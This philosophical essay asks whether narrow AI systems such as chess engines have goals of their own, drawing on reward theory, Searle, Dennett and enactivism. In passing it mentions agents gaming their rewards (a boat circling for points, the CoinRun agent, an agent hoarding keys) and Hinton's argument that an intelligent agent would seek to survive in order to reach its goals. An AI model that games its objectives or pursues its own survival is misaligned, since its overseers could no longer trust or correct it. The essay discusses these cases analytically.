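Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) point out in *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* that when a child invents a game and explains the rules, other people can play it immediately. Adults, too, can start working hard towards a goal that meant nothing to them a minute earlier.

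In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, and the easiest way would be to carry it there and drop it in. The rules of golf forbid this, and she accepts them because they make the game possible. Outside the game, she doesn't care whether there is a ball in the hole.

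The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Some people play because they want to win, for its own sake or for a prize. Others take up the goal of winning because they want the struggle. Suppose four friends play a board game in which the winner is whoever collects the most wool. None of them wanted wool before the game, but during it one of them is furious about losing a sheep farm. Afterwards they put the wool back in the box, and nobody feels any poorer. Nguyen calls such goals disposable. He also points to games like Twister, in which the fun lies in falling over, but only if the players were trying to stay up.

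Even if the friends' only goal were to have a nice evening, they couldn't have it without trying to win. If one of them kept losing on purpose and the others noticed, it would spoil the game. Katsafanas describes a similar mixture of aims in a skilled athlete, who wants to win but also wants opponents who might beat him. Defeating children wouldn't satisfy him, though it might if he cared only about winning.

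The friends stop caring about the points when the evening ends, but outside games people sometimes go on caring about points for years. Nguyen calls it "value capture" when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to act mainly on the simplified version. The man at the charity may begin by wanting fewer people to go hungry. After years of reporting how many households the charity has reached, he may care mostly about that number, and prefer a programme that gives a little to many households over one that gets a few out of poverty.

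This resembles the boat program that circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. But the man once cared about something else, and a conversation with a hungry family might remind him of it. Nothing suggests that the program ever had the goal of finishing the race, so the points did not replace an earlier goal.

### A closer match for the chess engine

People who compare human and machine goals often compare a machine's task with a person's largest project. For example, they might compare a chess engine's goal of winning with a woman's plan to start a family, which makes the engine's goal look thin. Much of this contrast would remain if the woman's plan were compared with her own goal of winning a game of chess on Tuesday evening, so the fact that the engine is a machine can't fully explain it.

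A chess player's aim of winning a single game is a better comparison for a chess engine's goal than her broader aims in life are. Similarly, an embryologist's task of grading one embryo is a better comparison for a program that ranks embryos. Other people decided what counts as winning for both the chess player and the engine. She doesn't need to think that checkmate is worth wanting in any deeper sense, and she isn't trying to become a different person. She looks for moves that lead to a win, and looks for others when her opponent blocks them, as a search-based engine does. It would be strange to say that she has no goal during the game because she won't care about it a few days later.

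The remaining differences mostly concern how the game fits into the rest of her life. She chose to play when she could have gone to the cinema, and she can stop playing chess if it takes up too many of her evenings. She can offer a draw to catch the last train, or abandon a winning position because her opponent has chest pains. She may try a risky opening because she is bored. She may also decide not to win too quickly against a nervous eight-year-old, whereas an engine's evaluation function gives a position the same score whoever the opponent is.

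Some of these differences exist because the engine's domain is narrow, not because it is a machine. An engine that receives only chess positions cannot take trains or chest pains into account, but a system that could read messages about them might. A wider domain would not by itself give the system a reason to play. The woman has a reason, even if it is only that she likes her opponent, and philosophers disagree about whether anything without a life or feelings could have one.

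## Whether a human aim can be written as a task objective

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. Unlike a game of chess, starting a family or ending poverty doesn't come with a score. If the hypothesis is right, such aims could be given one, and they would differ from a chess engine's goal only in how complicated the formula has to be.

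In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues made the related claim that the pursuit of reward can account for all the abilities that make up intelligence. A squirrel that only needs to stay fed, for example, has to recognise nuts, climb trees and remember where it buried its food. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats this claim as separate from the reward hypothesis. That seems right, because a simple reward might produce a very clever animal even if no formula captured what a person wants from life.

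Sutton's reward hypothesis doesn't require people to have a single reward signal in their brains. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a situation rather than all carrying the same signal. But it grants that having several drives isn't enough to refute the hypothesis, since a formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number.

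*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the reward hypothesis would be trivially true if a goal were just a fixed way of behaving, because every behaviour fits some reward, even a man's wandering around town. The hypothesis is only interesting if a goal is different from the behaviour it leads to.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does up to some point. The ranking also covers gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. They ask when a Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience and not on anything that happened earlier. They prove that one exists if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

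1. Completeness: given any two histories or gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. She is never without a view.
2. Transitivity: if she prefers the coast to the hills and the hills to the city, she prefers the coast to the city.
3. Independence: if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice. The shared chance of juice makes no difference.
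4. Continuity: if she ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on that experience, but it never reverses their order.

The last condition allows the value of a history to be the reward for its first step plus a discount times the value of the rest. If the reward for the first step is 2 and the discount is 0.5, continuations with values of 10 and 6 give histories with values of 7 and 5. The discount halves the gap between them but doesn't change their order.

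The other four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that they guarantee a utility function. This function already provides a kind of reward, the utility that each step adds to the history so far, but calculating it could require remembering the entire history. Temporal indifference removes that need, but ordinary aims easily violate it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of wanting to keep a promise. Suppose a woman would rather stay at home than visit her aunt, unless she has promised to visit. The promise reverses her preference, so a reward that depends only on her latest experience cannot represent what she wants.

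Sensible people can violate independence too. Suppose a charity's funder limits its expected spending in a district to $100,000. Plan A costs $100,000 and helps 1,000 people, while plan B costs $150,000 and helps 2,000. The programme's manager has to choose plan A. He then learns of a 50 per cent chance of a flood, which would cancel either plan before any money was spent. The expected cost of plan B is now $75,000, so he switches to it, although the flood affects both plans equally. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on an expected total can conflict with independence in this way.

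A mother who says that no amount of money would justify any risk to her child seems to reject continuity. Korinek and Balwit (2022) note in *Aligned with Whom* that no utility function can capture lexicographic preferences, in which one good takes absolute priority over another. But most parents who say such things still accept the risk of driving their children to the swimming pool, so they may not rank the outcomes this way.

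Psychologists have found many ways in which people choose inconsistently. Bowling and colleagues answer that the reward hypothesis is about people's goals, not how well they pursue them. This is a good answer when someone miscalculates a risk, but it doesn't help with promises or spending limits, because those are part of what the person is trying to achieve.

### A cleaning robot with two soaps

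*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that no Markov reward can express. There are two situations and two possible actions, and the agent must take a different action in each situation. An example would be a robot that cleans a kitchen and a bathroom in turn, using lemon or pine soap, for an owner who wants the rooms to smell different but doesn't mind which room gets which soap.

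A Markov reward can depend on the room the robot is in and the soap it uses there, but not on the soap it used in the other room. Suppose the reward is *a* for lemon and *b* for pine in the kitchen, and *c* for lemon and *d* for pine in the bathroom.

| Kitchen | Bathroom | Does the owner want this? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Pine | Yes | a + d |
| Pine | Lemon | Yes | b + c |
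| Lemon | Lemon | No | a + c |
| Pine | Pine | No | b + d |

The two wanted rows add up to *a + b + c + d*, and so do the two unwanted ones. If both wanted rows had a higher reward than both unwanted ones, their sum would be larger, which is impossible. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor in every row.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small artificial worlds, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed with a Markov reward. Such tasks were more common when the acceptable ways of behaving differed more from one another.

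The usual reply is that the robot just needs a better description of its situation. If that description includes the soap it used last, the reward can give one point whenever the robot uses the other soap, which solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others fixed the original example this way in later work. Chess programs similarly record whether a king has moved, because a player may not castle after moving her king, and the arrangement of the pieces doesn't always show whether she has.

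This reply is correct, but *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that adding the whole history to the description makes the number of possible situations grow exponentially. A record of which of two soaps the robot used on each of its last thirty visits can take about a billion forms. The designer therefore has to keep only the parts of the history that matter. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes rewards with a small built-in memory, which can handle many tasks that depend on the past, but not those that require an unlimited count of how often something has happened.

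An agent can also learn what to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) presents algorithms for this, using examples such as a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't had it yet. But the robot can learn this only if it is already rewarded differently for coffee that someone asked for and coffee that nobody wanted. A promise, a debt of gratitude or an old quarrel may start to matter in a person's life after twenty years, and nobody could list all such things beforehand.

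In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the acceptable behaviour includes what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. More memory would not help here. Similarly, a woman may want to be someone who would look after her partner if he fell seriously ill. If he stays healthy, her life may be the same whether or not she is that person. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that two ways of behaving are equally good if they lead to the same histories. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but the woman's partner might think it matters whether she would look after him, even if he never falls ill.

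### Ending poverty

An obvious score for the man at the charity to use is the number of people living below the World Bank's international poverty line. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into dollars with equal purchasing power and took the median, which was Burkina Faso's $3.04 a day. It rounded this to $3.00, which replaced the old line of $2.15. Its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million.

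This didn't mean that anyone had become poorer. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the new data put the incomes of the world's poorest people higher than before, even after inflation. If the Bank had raised the line only with inflation, to $2.38, it would have estimated about 540 million people for 2024 instead of 817 million. Most of the further increase came from low-income countries raising their own poverty lines, mainly because better surveys recorded more consumption.

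The Bank had reasons for changing the line, but none of them could have come from the aim of reducing the count, because setting the line at zero would reduce the count the most.

The count can also mislead when the line stays fixed. Suppose four people live below it and the charity can give away 30 cents a day. Plan A helps the two people closest to the line, and plan B gives everything to the poorest.

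| | Before | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | $2.90 | $3.00 | $2.90 |
| Weaver | $2.80 | $3.00 | $2.80 |
| Porter | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Widow | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.30 |
| People below $3.00 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total shortfall | $3.30 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 5.05 | 5.00 | 3.94 |

Plan A halves the headcount but does nothing for the two poorest people. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that a headcount ignores how far people are below the poverty line. The count would stay the same if the widow lost her last dollar.

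A defender of the reward hypothesis can fairly say that this only shows that the headcount is a bad score. The two plans score equally on total shortfall. Squaring each shortfall before adding them up, as the economists Foster, Greer and Thorbecke proposed in 1984, makes plan B score much better. But cubing the shortfalls would favour the widow even more, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which power to use. The man has to decide how much more a cent matters to her than to the weaver.

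Sen's larger objection is that income is the wrong measure of poverty. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he describes poverty as a lack of basic capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be things that people have reason to value, such as being well fed or taking part in the life of a community. Money is one means to these, and a man who cannot walk may need more of it than his neighbour to get to work. A rich woman who fasts may eat as little as a starving woman, but she isn't poor, because she could choose to eat.

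A record of what the two women ate would not show that difference, because the difference lies in what each of them could have done. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) discusses tasks that depend on what is possible and not just on what happens. A score can partly include opportunities, for example by checking whether each child lives near a school. The World Bank itself publishes a multidimensional measure that goes beyond income and consumption. To calculate such a measure, someone has to choose its dimensions and give each a weight, even if the public is still discussing which capabilities matter most. Sen wanted the public to have that discussion, and he declined to draw up a single list of capabilities for all purposes.

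### Becoming a parent

A crude score for starting a family might pay one point when the woman gives birth. It would count adoption as a failure, though this is easy to correct. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a difficulty that more careful wording does not remove. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People normally make a big personal decision by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and how much they would value it.
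2. A woman who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her.
3. Having a child may also change what she values. She may now care most about travel and quiet mornings, and later care far more about her child.
4. She therefore cannot work out in the normal way how much she would value being a parent. Even if she could, it would be unclear whether her present values or her later ones should decide.

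Paul suggests that she could instead ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become.

One objection to the second step is that she can ask other parents, or read surveys about how satisfied they are. Paul answers that if she based her decision on such evidence, she would be setting aside her own point of view in one of the most personal choices of her life. But people don't usually mind relying on other patients' results when they choose a medical treatment. Whether parenthood is different seems to depend on how much weight one gives to a person's own imagination, especially about something she is likely to imagine badly.

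In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that the calculation is still possible. If the woman doesn't know how much she would value being a parent, she can treat this like any other uncertainty, giving each possibility a probability and taking the weighted average. If her values would change, she can weigh the values of her present and future selves and combine them, much as a committee might combine its members' opinions.

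Suppose that she now gives parenthood a value of 4 and a life without children a value of 6. If she had a child, she would come to give parenthood a 9. If she didn't, her values would stay the same, so a life without children scores 6 whatever the weights. If her present and future values count equally, parenthood scores 6.5, which is more than 6. If her present values have a weight of 70 per cent, it scores only 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. The result changes when the weight of her present values passes 60 per cent.

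Pettigrew leaves people much freedom in choosing these weights, so the woman must decide how far to defer to the person she would become before she can use the formula. That was the question Paul had raised. The values of her present and future selves also have to be on a common scale. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that a utility has no meaning apart from the ranking it represents. Multiplying all of her future self's values by ten would leave that self's preferences unchanged, but the formula would then favour parenthood by a wide margin even at 70 per cent. Pettigrew is aware of this problem, and philosophers and economists face the same one when they compare the satisfaction of different people.

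His reply shows that a decision can be made by calculation even if it changes the person's values. A ranking of whole lives can include lives in which the person's values change, and it can meet all five of Bowling and colleagues' conditions. But the woman has to construct this ranking, and choosing the weights is already a large part of deciding whether to have a child.

### The reasons behind a ranking

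Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a utility function can represent even the values someone has now. They describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If she found the two countries equally good, an extra hundred dollars a year in the second would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. They cite experiments suggesting that people have such gaps.

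She has to live somewhere, and some score will fit whatever she chooses, but that score would give political freedom a weight she never set. A system that maximised the score would apply that weight to all her later decisions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that a reward function can encode only goals without gaps of this kind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference contains too little information to represent a value, because it records that one thing is better than another but not why. Suppose two men at the charity both prefer building schools to handing out cash. One thinks schooling raises incomes, and the other thinks nobody should grow up unable to read. If a trial finds that the schools have no effect on incomes, only the first man has a reason to change his mind. To predict this, one would need to know their reasons as well as their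 preference.

This argument is weaker if the ranking is complete, because a complete ranking would include schools that leave incomes unchanged, and the two men would rank those differently. But neither of them may have thought about such schools before the trial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they need them. If that is right, people often don't yet have the complete ranking that Bowling and colleagues start from.

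None of this is an argument against formal models in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one in which a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then decides. Abel and Ho list other ways to write down goals that can express more than a Markov reward. These include temporal logic, which can state that one thing must happen before another, and programs like those Davidson and colleagues wrote for games people invented. Abel and Ho suspect that every account of goals will turn out to describe preferences of some kind. They may be right, but this claim is much weaker than Sutton's if those preferences can have gaps that people can fill in as they go along.

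### What someone has to settle first

A chess player's aim of winning a particular game can be written as a formula with little loss. The rules rank the possible results, the program can record everything from earlier in the game that still matters, and the aim expires when the game ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learned rewards can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a single scale. The government of Togo used such a scale when it paid people in order of estimated consumption, and a clinic uses one when it transfers the embryo with the highest score.

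Even a modest personal aim can go wrong when someone turns it into points. Abel and Ho discuss a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she gives herself points whenever she runs faster than the day before. She can collect the most points by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. The scheme works only if she also loses points for getting slower. A human runner would probably never notice the loophole, because she knows the points are meant to help her reach her marathon goal.

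A designer also needs to know where the agent will work. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A robot's owner can usually say which house it will clean. A charity worker, however, may move from a village programme to a government ministry. He would describe his aim in the same words in both places, but few ways of scoring his work in the first job would make sense in the second.

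He can still write a score for this year's programme, and he probably should, because without one he might never find out that he was helping the wrong people. If he started with the headcount and then saw what it meant for the widow, he would replace it with something like the squared shortfall, because he cared about her and the headcount had left that out.

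## Assigned goals and goals of one's own

The man at the charity could reject the headcount because he cared about the widow. A chess engine can't reject its evaluation function in this way because it has nothing else to judge the function by. This suggests that his goal is his own and that the engine's belongs to its programmers. But where a goal came from can't be all that matters, because people often get their goals from others too. A daughter may want to run the family bakery because her parents raised her to want it, and we would still say that the goal is hers. Philosophers disagree about what else matters.

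### The heat-seeking missile

Perhaps a goal is one's own if one feels a desire for it. A heat-seeking missile is a useful test case. A sensor in its nose detects the heat of an aircraft's engine, and the missile steers according to how fast the direction to that heat is changing. If the direction swings left at 2 degrees per second, the missile might turn left at 8 degrees per second. Once the direction stops changing while the distance shrinks, the missile and the aircraft are on course to collide. If the pilot banks, the direction starts to change again, and the missile turns too.

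In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung calls a system minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them despite disturbances. He uses "aims for" in Dennett's sense, so the missile meets this definition. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state.

Hardly anyone thinks that a heat-seeking missile is eager to hit an aircraft, or disappointed when it follows a flare instead. Goals and feelings can occur separately in people too. A woman who wants a family still has that goal during dreamless sleep, and a man who has given up smoking may crave a cigarette without intending to smoke one.

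List (2025) prefers definitions with few built-in assumptions. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he defines a desire, without mentioning feelings, as a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states, and a belief as a representation of what things are like. Dung also leaves consciousness out of his account of agency, partly because consciousness is so hard to study that including it would make every question about agency equally contested.

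These are decisions about how to use words, and they don't show that feelings are unimportant. The sleeping woman would feel something if she woke up and thought about children, whereas the missile presumably never feels anything. Perhaps a goal can matter to its owner only if the owner can feel. But steering towards something is different from feeling a desire for it, and evidence of the steering isn't automatically evidence of the feeling.

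### Goals borrowed from makers and users

Philosophers call the property of being about something, or directed at it, "intentionality". A shopping list has this property only because someone uses the marks on it to stand for milk and eggs, so its intentionality is derived. If the shopper's thought of milk doesn't depend on anyone using it that way, its intentionality is original. Goals are directed at outcomes, so one can also ask whether their intentionality is original or derived.

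Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that any intentionality a computer seems to have is really in the minds of the people who program and use it. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. His argument has three steps:

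1. A program only specifies how to handle symbols according to their form.
2. Someone can follow such instructions perfectly without knowing what the symbols are about.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for intentionality, and a computer that has nothing else to offer has none of its own.

Suppose the symbols in Searle's Chinese room encode chess positions and the rules are those of a chess engine. The man in the room follows the rules, passes out symbols and eventually beats a grandmaster. He isn't trying to win, because he doesn't know he is playing chess. We may still say that the engine wants to win, just as we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle thinks we talk like this because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

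The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of the system. A chess player wants to win even though no single brain cell does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can respond that his head now holds two sets of beliefs and aims, much as one computer can run two programs, and that asking him what he wants reveals only one set. Searle finds this absurd. His story shows that whoever carries out the rules need not share the goal they serve, but it doesn't rule out that something else in the room has that goal. Each side seems to rely on its own intuition about this.

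Searle doesn't think that adding a camera and legs would help, because the man could sit inside the robot and move its legs by passing out symbols, without knowing that the robot has legs. But Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He considers it an empirical question whether something made of different materials could do what brains do.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa reaches a similar conclusion about goals without relying on claims about understanding. She grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and act in them on its own, according to some goal or norm. But she argues that the goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system.

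Popa's example is an app that monitors people's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it in advance, and it suggests a helpline. In uncertain cases, it overestimates the risk that a user will harm herself. This is the better mistake because the designers want people to seek help; the workings of the software alone don't explain why it is better. If the app sets itself further goals, Popa regards them as sub-goals of this one. She contrasts such systems with organisms, whose goals of survival and reproduction don't come from a research project.

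She is mainly concerned with responsibility. If the app misses a relapse, people should ask what its designers intended and who approved it. That is a good reason to track the designers' goals, but it doesn't tell us whether the system has goals of its own. A dog's owner may be responsible for a bite even though the dog had its own reasons for biting.

The agent that learned to collect more keys than it could use is a harder case for Popa. Its designers wanted it to open chests, and the extra keys didn't help with that, so it is difficult to call collecting them a sub-goal of anything the designers wanted. Popa can reply that the agent failed to serve their goal, as she says of a Mars rover that falls into a hole, and that they should improve its design. That reply leaves open whose goal it was to collect the keys. If it was a goal at all, only the agent seems able to have had it.

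### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep in a capsule until then. A fixed building could not move if somebody decided to put a motorway through it, so the sleeper designs a giant robot to carry the capsule until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and compete with other people's robots for supplies. The sleeper cannot instruct it while asleep, so it has to make its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot may persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

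On Searle's view, the robot's only real purpose is the sleeper's. Dennett argues that anyone who says this has to say the same about people. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that organisms are survival machines for their genes. The sleeper built the robot to carry a body through four centuries, and natural selection built our bodies to carry genes into the next generation. If existing to serve something else makes the robot's goals merely derived, then ours are derived too, and if our goals are still our own, the robot's could be as well.

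An opponent can answer that the sleeper really wants to survive, whereas genes want nothing, and that nobody can get a purpose from something that has none. Dennett accepts that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but replies that it still favours designs for some reasons and not others. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm, and this was the reason long before anyone could state it.

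This reply seems to help the robot, because if a mindless process can produce creatures with goals of their own, then a machine isn't disqualified just because something else produced it. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) describes his surprise that philosophers dismissed his suggestion as too radical when the biology wasn't controversial. But the robot may still lack something that people have. Someone can accept all of the biology and still think, as Searle does, that brains do something a program can't.

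It is also unclear how far the argument applies to narrow systems. Dennett points out that people can ignore what their genes "built" them for and choose something else to live for, as the woman does if she adopts. His robot can also abandon its mission. A chess engine cannot take up a different goal, so it lacks the feature that makes the robot's case most persuasive.

### Functions without a designer's say-so

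The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains how a history of selection can give something a purpose that nobody had in mind. Roughly, a thing's "proper function" is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists now. On this account, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood.

Dennett illustrates a similar principle with the coin detector in a drinks machine. It was built to accept American quarters, which it identifies by features such as weight and size. Then someone moves it to Panama, where older quarter-balboa coins are so similar that the detector accepts them too. He says that accepting the first quarter-balboa is a mistake unless somebody chose the detector for this new job. If the local drinks company did, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is from then on a mistake, even though nothing inside the detector has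 changed.

Training is also a kind of selection. AlphaZero has the weights it has because earlier adjustments led to wins, so one could say that its way of choosing moves has the function of winning. This isn't enough to make winning its goal, since a heart has a function but no goals. A system's function may also differ from what it does. In CoinRun, running right earned points only because it led to the coin. By Millikan's standard, the agent's behaviour probably had the function of reaching the coin, so it malfunctioned when the agent ran past. But someone predicting the agent's next move would have done better to assume that it was heading right than that it was heading for the coin.

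Dretske told Dennett that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was built, but might acquire it by learning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period and what follows, and that any such line would be arbitrary. This is a fair objection for animals, which keep learning, but a weaker one for a network whose developers freeze its weights on a particular day. Still, it would be odd if freezing the weights gave the network a goal of its own that it didn't have the day before.

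### Something to lose

A system can have a function even if nothing matters to it. According to the enactive approach, a research programme in cognitive science, things can matter only to a being that has to keep itself in existence. The April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* presents this view with the help of Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque.

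The argument starts with the living cell, which constantly makes its own parts, including the membrane around it. In 2005 Di Paolo noticed a tension between the cell's need to let in matter and energy to rebuild itself and its need to stay separate from its surroundings. The cell therefore adjusts what it lets through according to what it needs at the time. Because it could fail, some things are good for it and others are bad, which isn't true of a stone.

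Di Paolo concludes that an AI system would care about its survival only if it had a body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that any of them would last. The body needn't look human. As Quanta Magazine explains, today's language models don't meet this condition, because what they write has no effect on what they are. A chess engine doesn't meet it either, since losing a game doesn't damage it. The missile is even further from meeting it, because it destroys itself when it succeeds.

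Di Paolo's example of a machine that would care is a robot that gradually loses its skills unless it uses them, but can overheat when it does. It needs those skills to restore its temperature and energy, so it can't stop using them. If someone gave it a job, it might ask to do it the next day. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably suggest that they go to Mars themselves because the trip was too risky for it.

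The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. Its survival would then be a means to someone else's goals. Di Paolo, by contrast, holds that an agent must care about existing before it can have goals of its own.

The main difficulty for this view is that people have goals that don't help them stay alive. A hunger striker may die for a political cause that is plainly his own. An enactivist can reply that people maintain an identity as well as a body, and that the hunger striker might feel he would lose his identity by eating. This reply is plausible, but if maintaining an identity is enough, it is less obvious that a machine would need a fragile body to have goals of its own.

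Some existing machines also do a little to keep themselves running. A laptop slows down when it gets too hot, and a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger, but neither seems to care about anything. Di Paolo could correctly reply that a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact until someone charges it, whereas a starving cell breaks down. The need to avoid breaking down may well explain how animals came to care about things, but the enactive argument holds only if nothing could come to care in any other way.

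### Degrees of agency

Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of looking for one property that makes a goal a system's own, so a system can score high on one dimension and low on another. His example of minimal goal-directedness is a chess engine. Applying his definitions more widely gives roughly the following results.

| Dimension | Missile | Chess engine with hand-written rules | Cat |
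|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeks out certain states; at a higher level, works out the value of possible outcomes | Minimal | Higher, since it compares outcomes | At least minimal |
| Autonomy: starts acting by itself and learns about the world | None | None | High |
| Efficacy: affects the world without anyone's help | High | Low | High |
| Planning: uses learned means to distant ends | None | None | At least minimal |
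| Intentionality: has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | None | None | Unclear |

Like Butlin, Dung counts only those means that a system has learned to use, so the engine's planning does not count, although AlphaGo's does. One could drop this requirement and keep the rest of the account.

Autonomy and intentionality bear most on whether a goal is a system's own or was assigned to it. A highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer didn't intend, as a cat acquires new preferences during its life. A system with the highest degree of intentionality can also approve or reject its own reasons.

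One objection is that these scores measure what a system can do, not whether anything matters to it. Dung allows that a being could conceivably score the maximum on all five dimensions without being conscious. He replies that an account of agency should be useful for comparing animals and machines without first having to settle what consciousness is. This seems reasonable, but someone who thinks a goal of one's own requires feeling can accept every score in the table and still deny that a high-scoring machine has goals of its own.

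### Needing to mention goals

List asks whether we have to treat a system as an agent to explain what it does. Dennett's intentional stance defines an agent as a system we have to treat this way. List takes the need to do so only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

List thinks that people pass this test, because we could hardly explain how they vote by describing their neurons, and that thermostats and chess computers fail it. We can describe a chess computer as a rule that leads from each position to the next, without mentioning goals or choices. The missile also fails, because the rule about turning explains its flight. But if an AI system were too complex to explain this way, List would be willing to credit it with beliefs, desires and choices.

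List's verdict on chess computers seems too quick. Nobody could write out a strong engine's rule position by position. The practical way to state the rule is that the engine picks the move that leads to the best score, and List himself notes that a rule that refers to this score may not have eliminated the choice.

List has an easier answer than Dennett to the worry that a system would lose its goals if someone found a mechanical way to predict it. On List's view, the discovery would leave the system unchanged and affect only what we have reason to believe about it.

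### Evidence about narrow systems

A narrow domain doesn't by itself rule out a goal of one's own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar senses very little of the world, yet Dung counts it as minimally goal-directed, and for an enactivist its need for sugar is its own. For an enactivist, it matters what happens when the system stops acting. A bacterium that stops feeding will eventually die, whereas an intact copy of a program that ranks embryos will still give the same scores after ten years without use. If engineers built a machine that did only one thing but had to keep doing it to hold itself together, Di Paolo would have reason to take its goal seriously.

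Searle would need evidence about how brains produce intentionality and whether a machine's hardware does the same. Better performance would not change his mind, since he already grants that the man in the room gives perfect answers. Popa would need to see a goal that people had neither given the system nor built it to find for them. Millikan's account also depends on history. A trained network's history is easier to investigate than an animal's, because developers can retrain the network with the coin in a different place but nobody can rerun the evolution of the frog.

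More ordinary experiments bear on Dung's account. Psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food and then put it off that food, for example by making it ill after it eats some. If the rat then presses less, even before the lever delivers any more of the food, it was pressing to get the food and not just from habit. A search-based chess engine passes a similar test, since it gives up its queen more readily as soon as a programmer lowers the queen's value. But the rat went off the food because eating it had made the rat ill, whereas the engine values its queen less only because a programmer changed a number.

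## What a narrow system's goal does and does not predict

If a programmer lowers the value a chess engine assigns to a queen, a chess player can predict fairly well how the engine's play will change. Assuming that the engine wants to win is a good way to make such predictions. The assumption is much less reliable when people use it to predict things other than moves, such as what the engine would do if someone tried to switch it off.

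### Three goals that agree on every legal move

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that a chess program aims at winning, or at something close to it, if only legal moves are considered, but denies that it is trying to win in any wider sense. When an opponent makes an illegal move, the program doesn't claim the game or cheat in return. It doesn't look for more games to win or try to annoy human opponents.

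One of the author's reasons is that the program gets no reward for winning once its training is over. This doesn't count for much, since a search-based engine still uses its evaluation function at every move. A better reason is that many different goals recommend the same legal moves, and training never has to choose between them. Consider three candidates:

| Situation | Win this game by any means | Pick the best legal move and ignore everything else | Win this game unless someone wants to stop |
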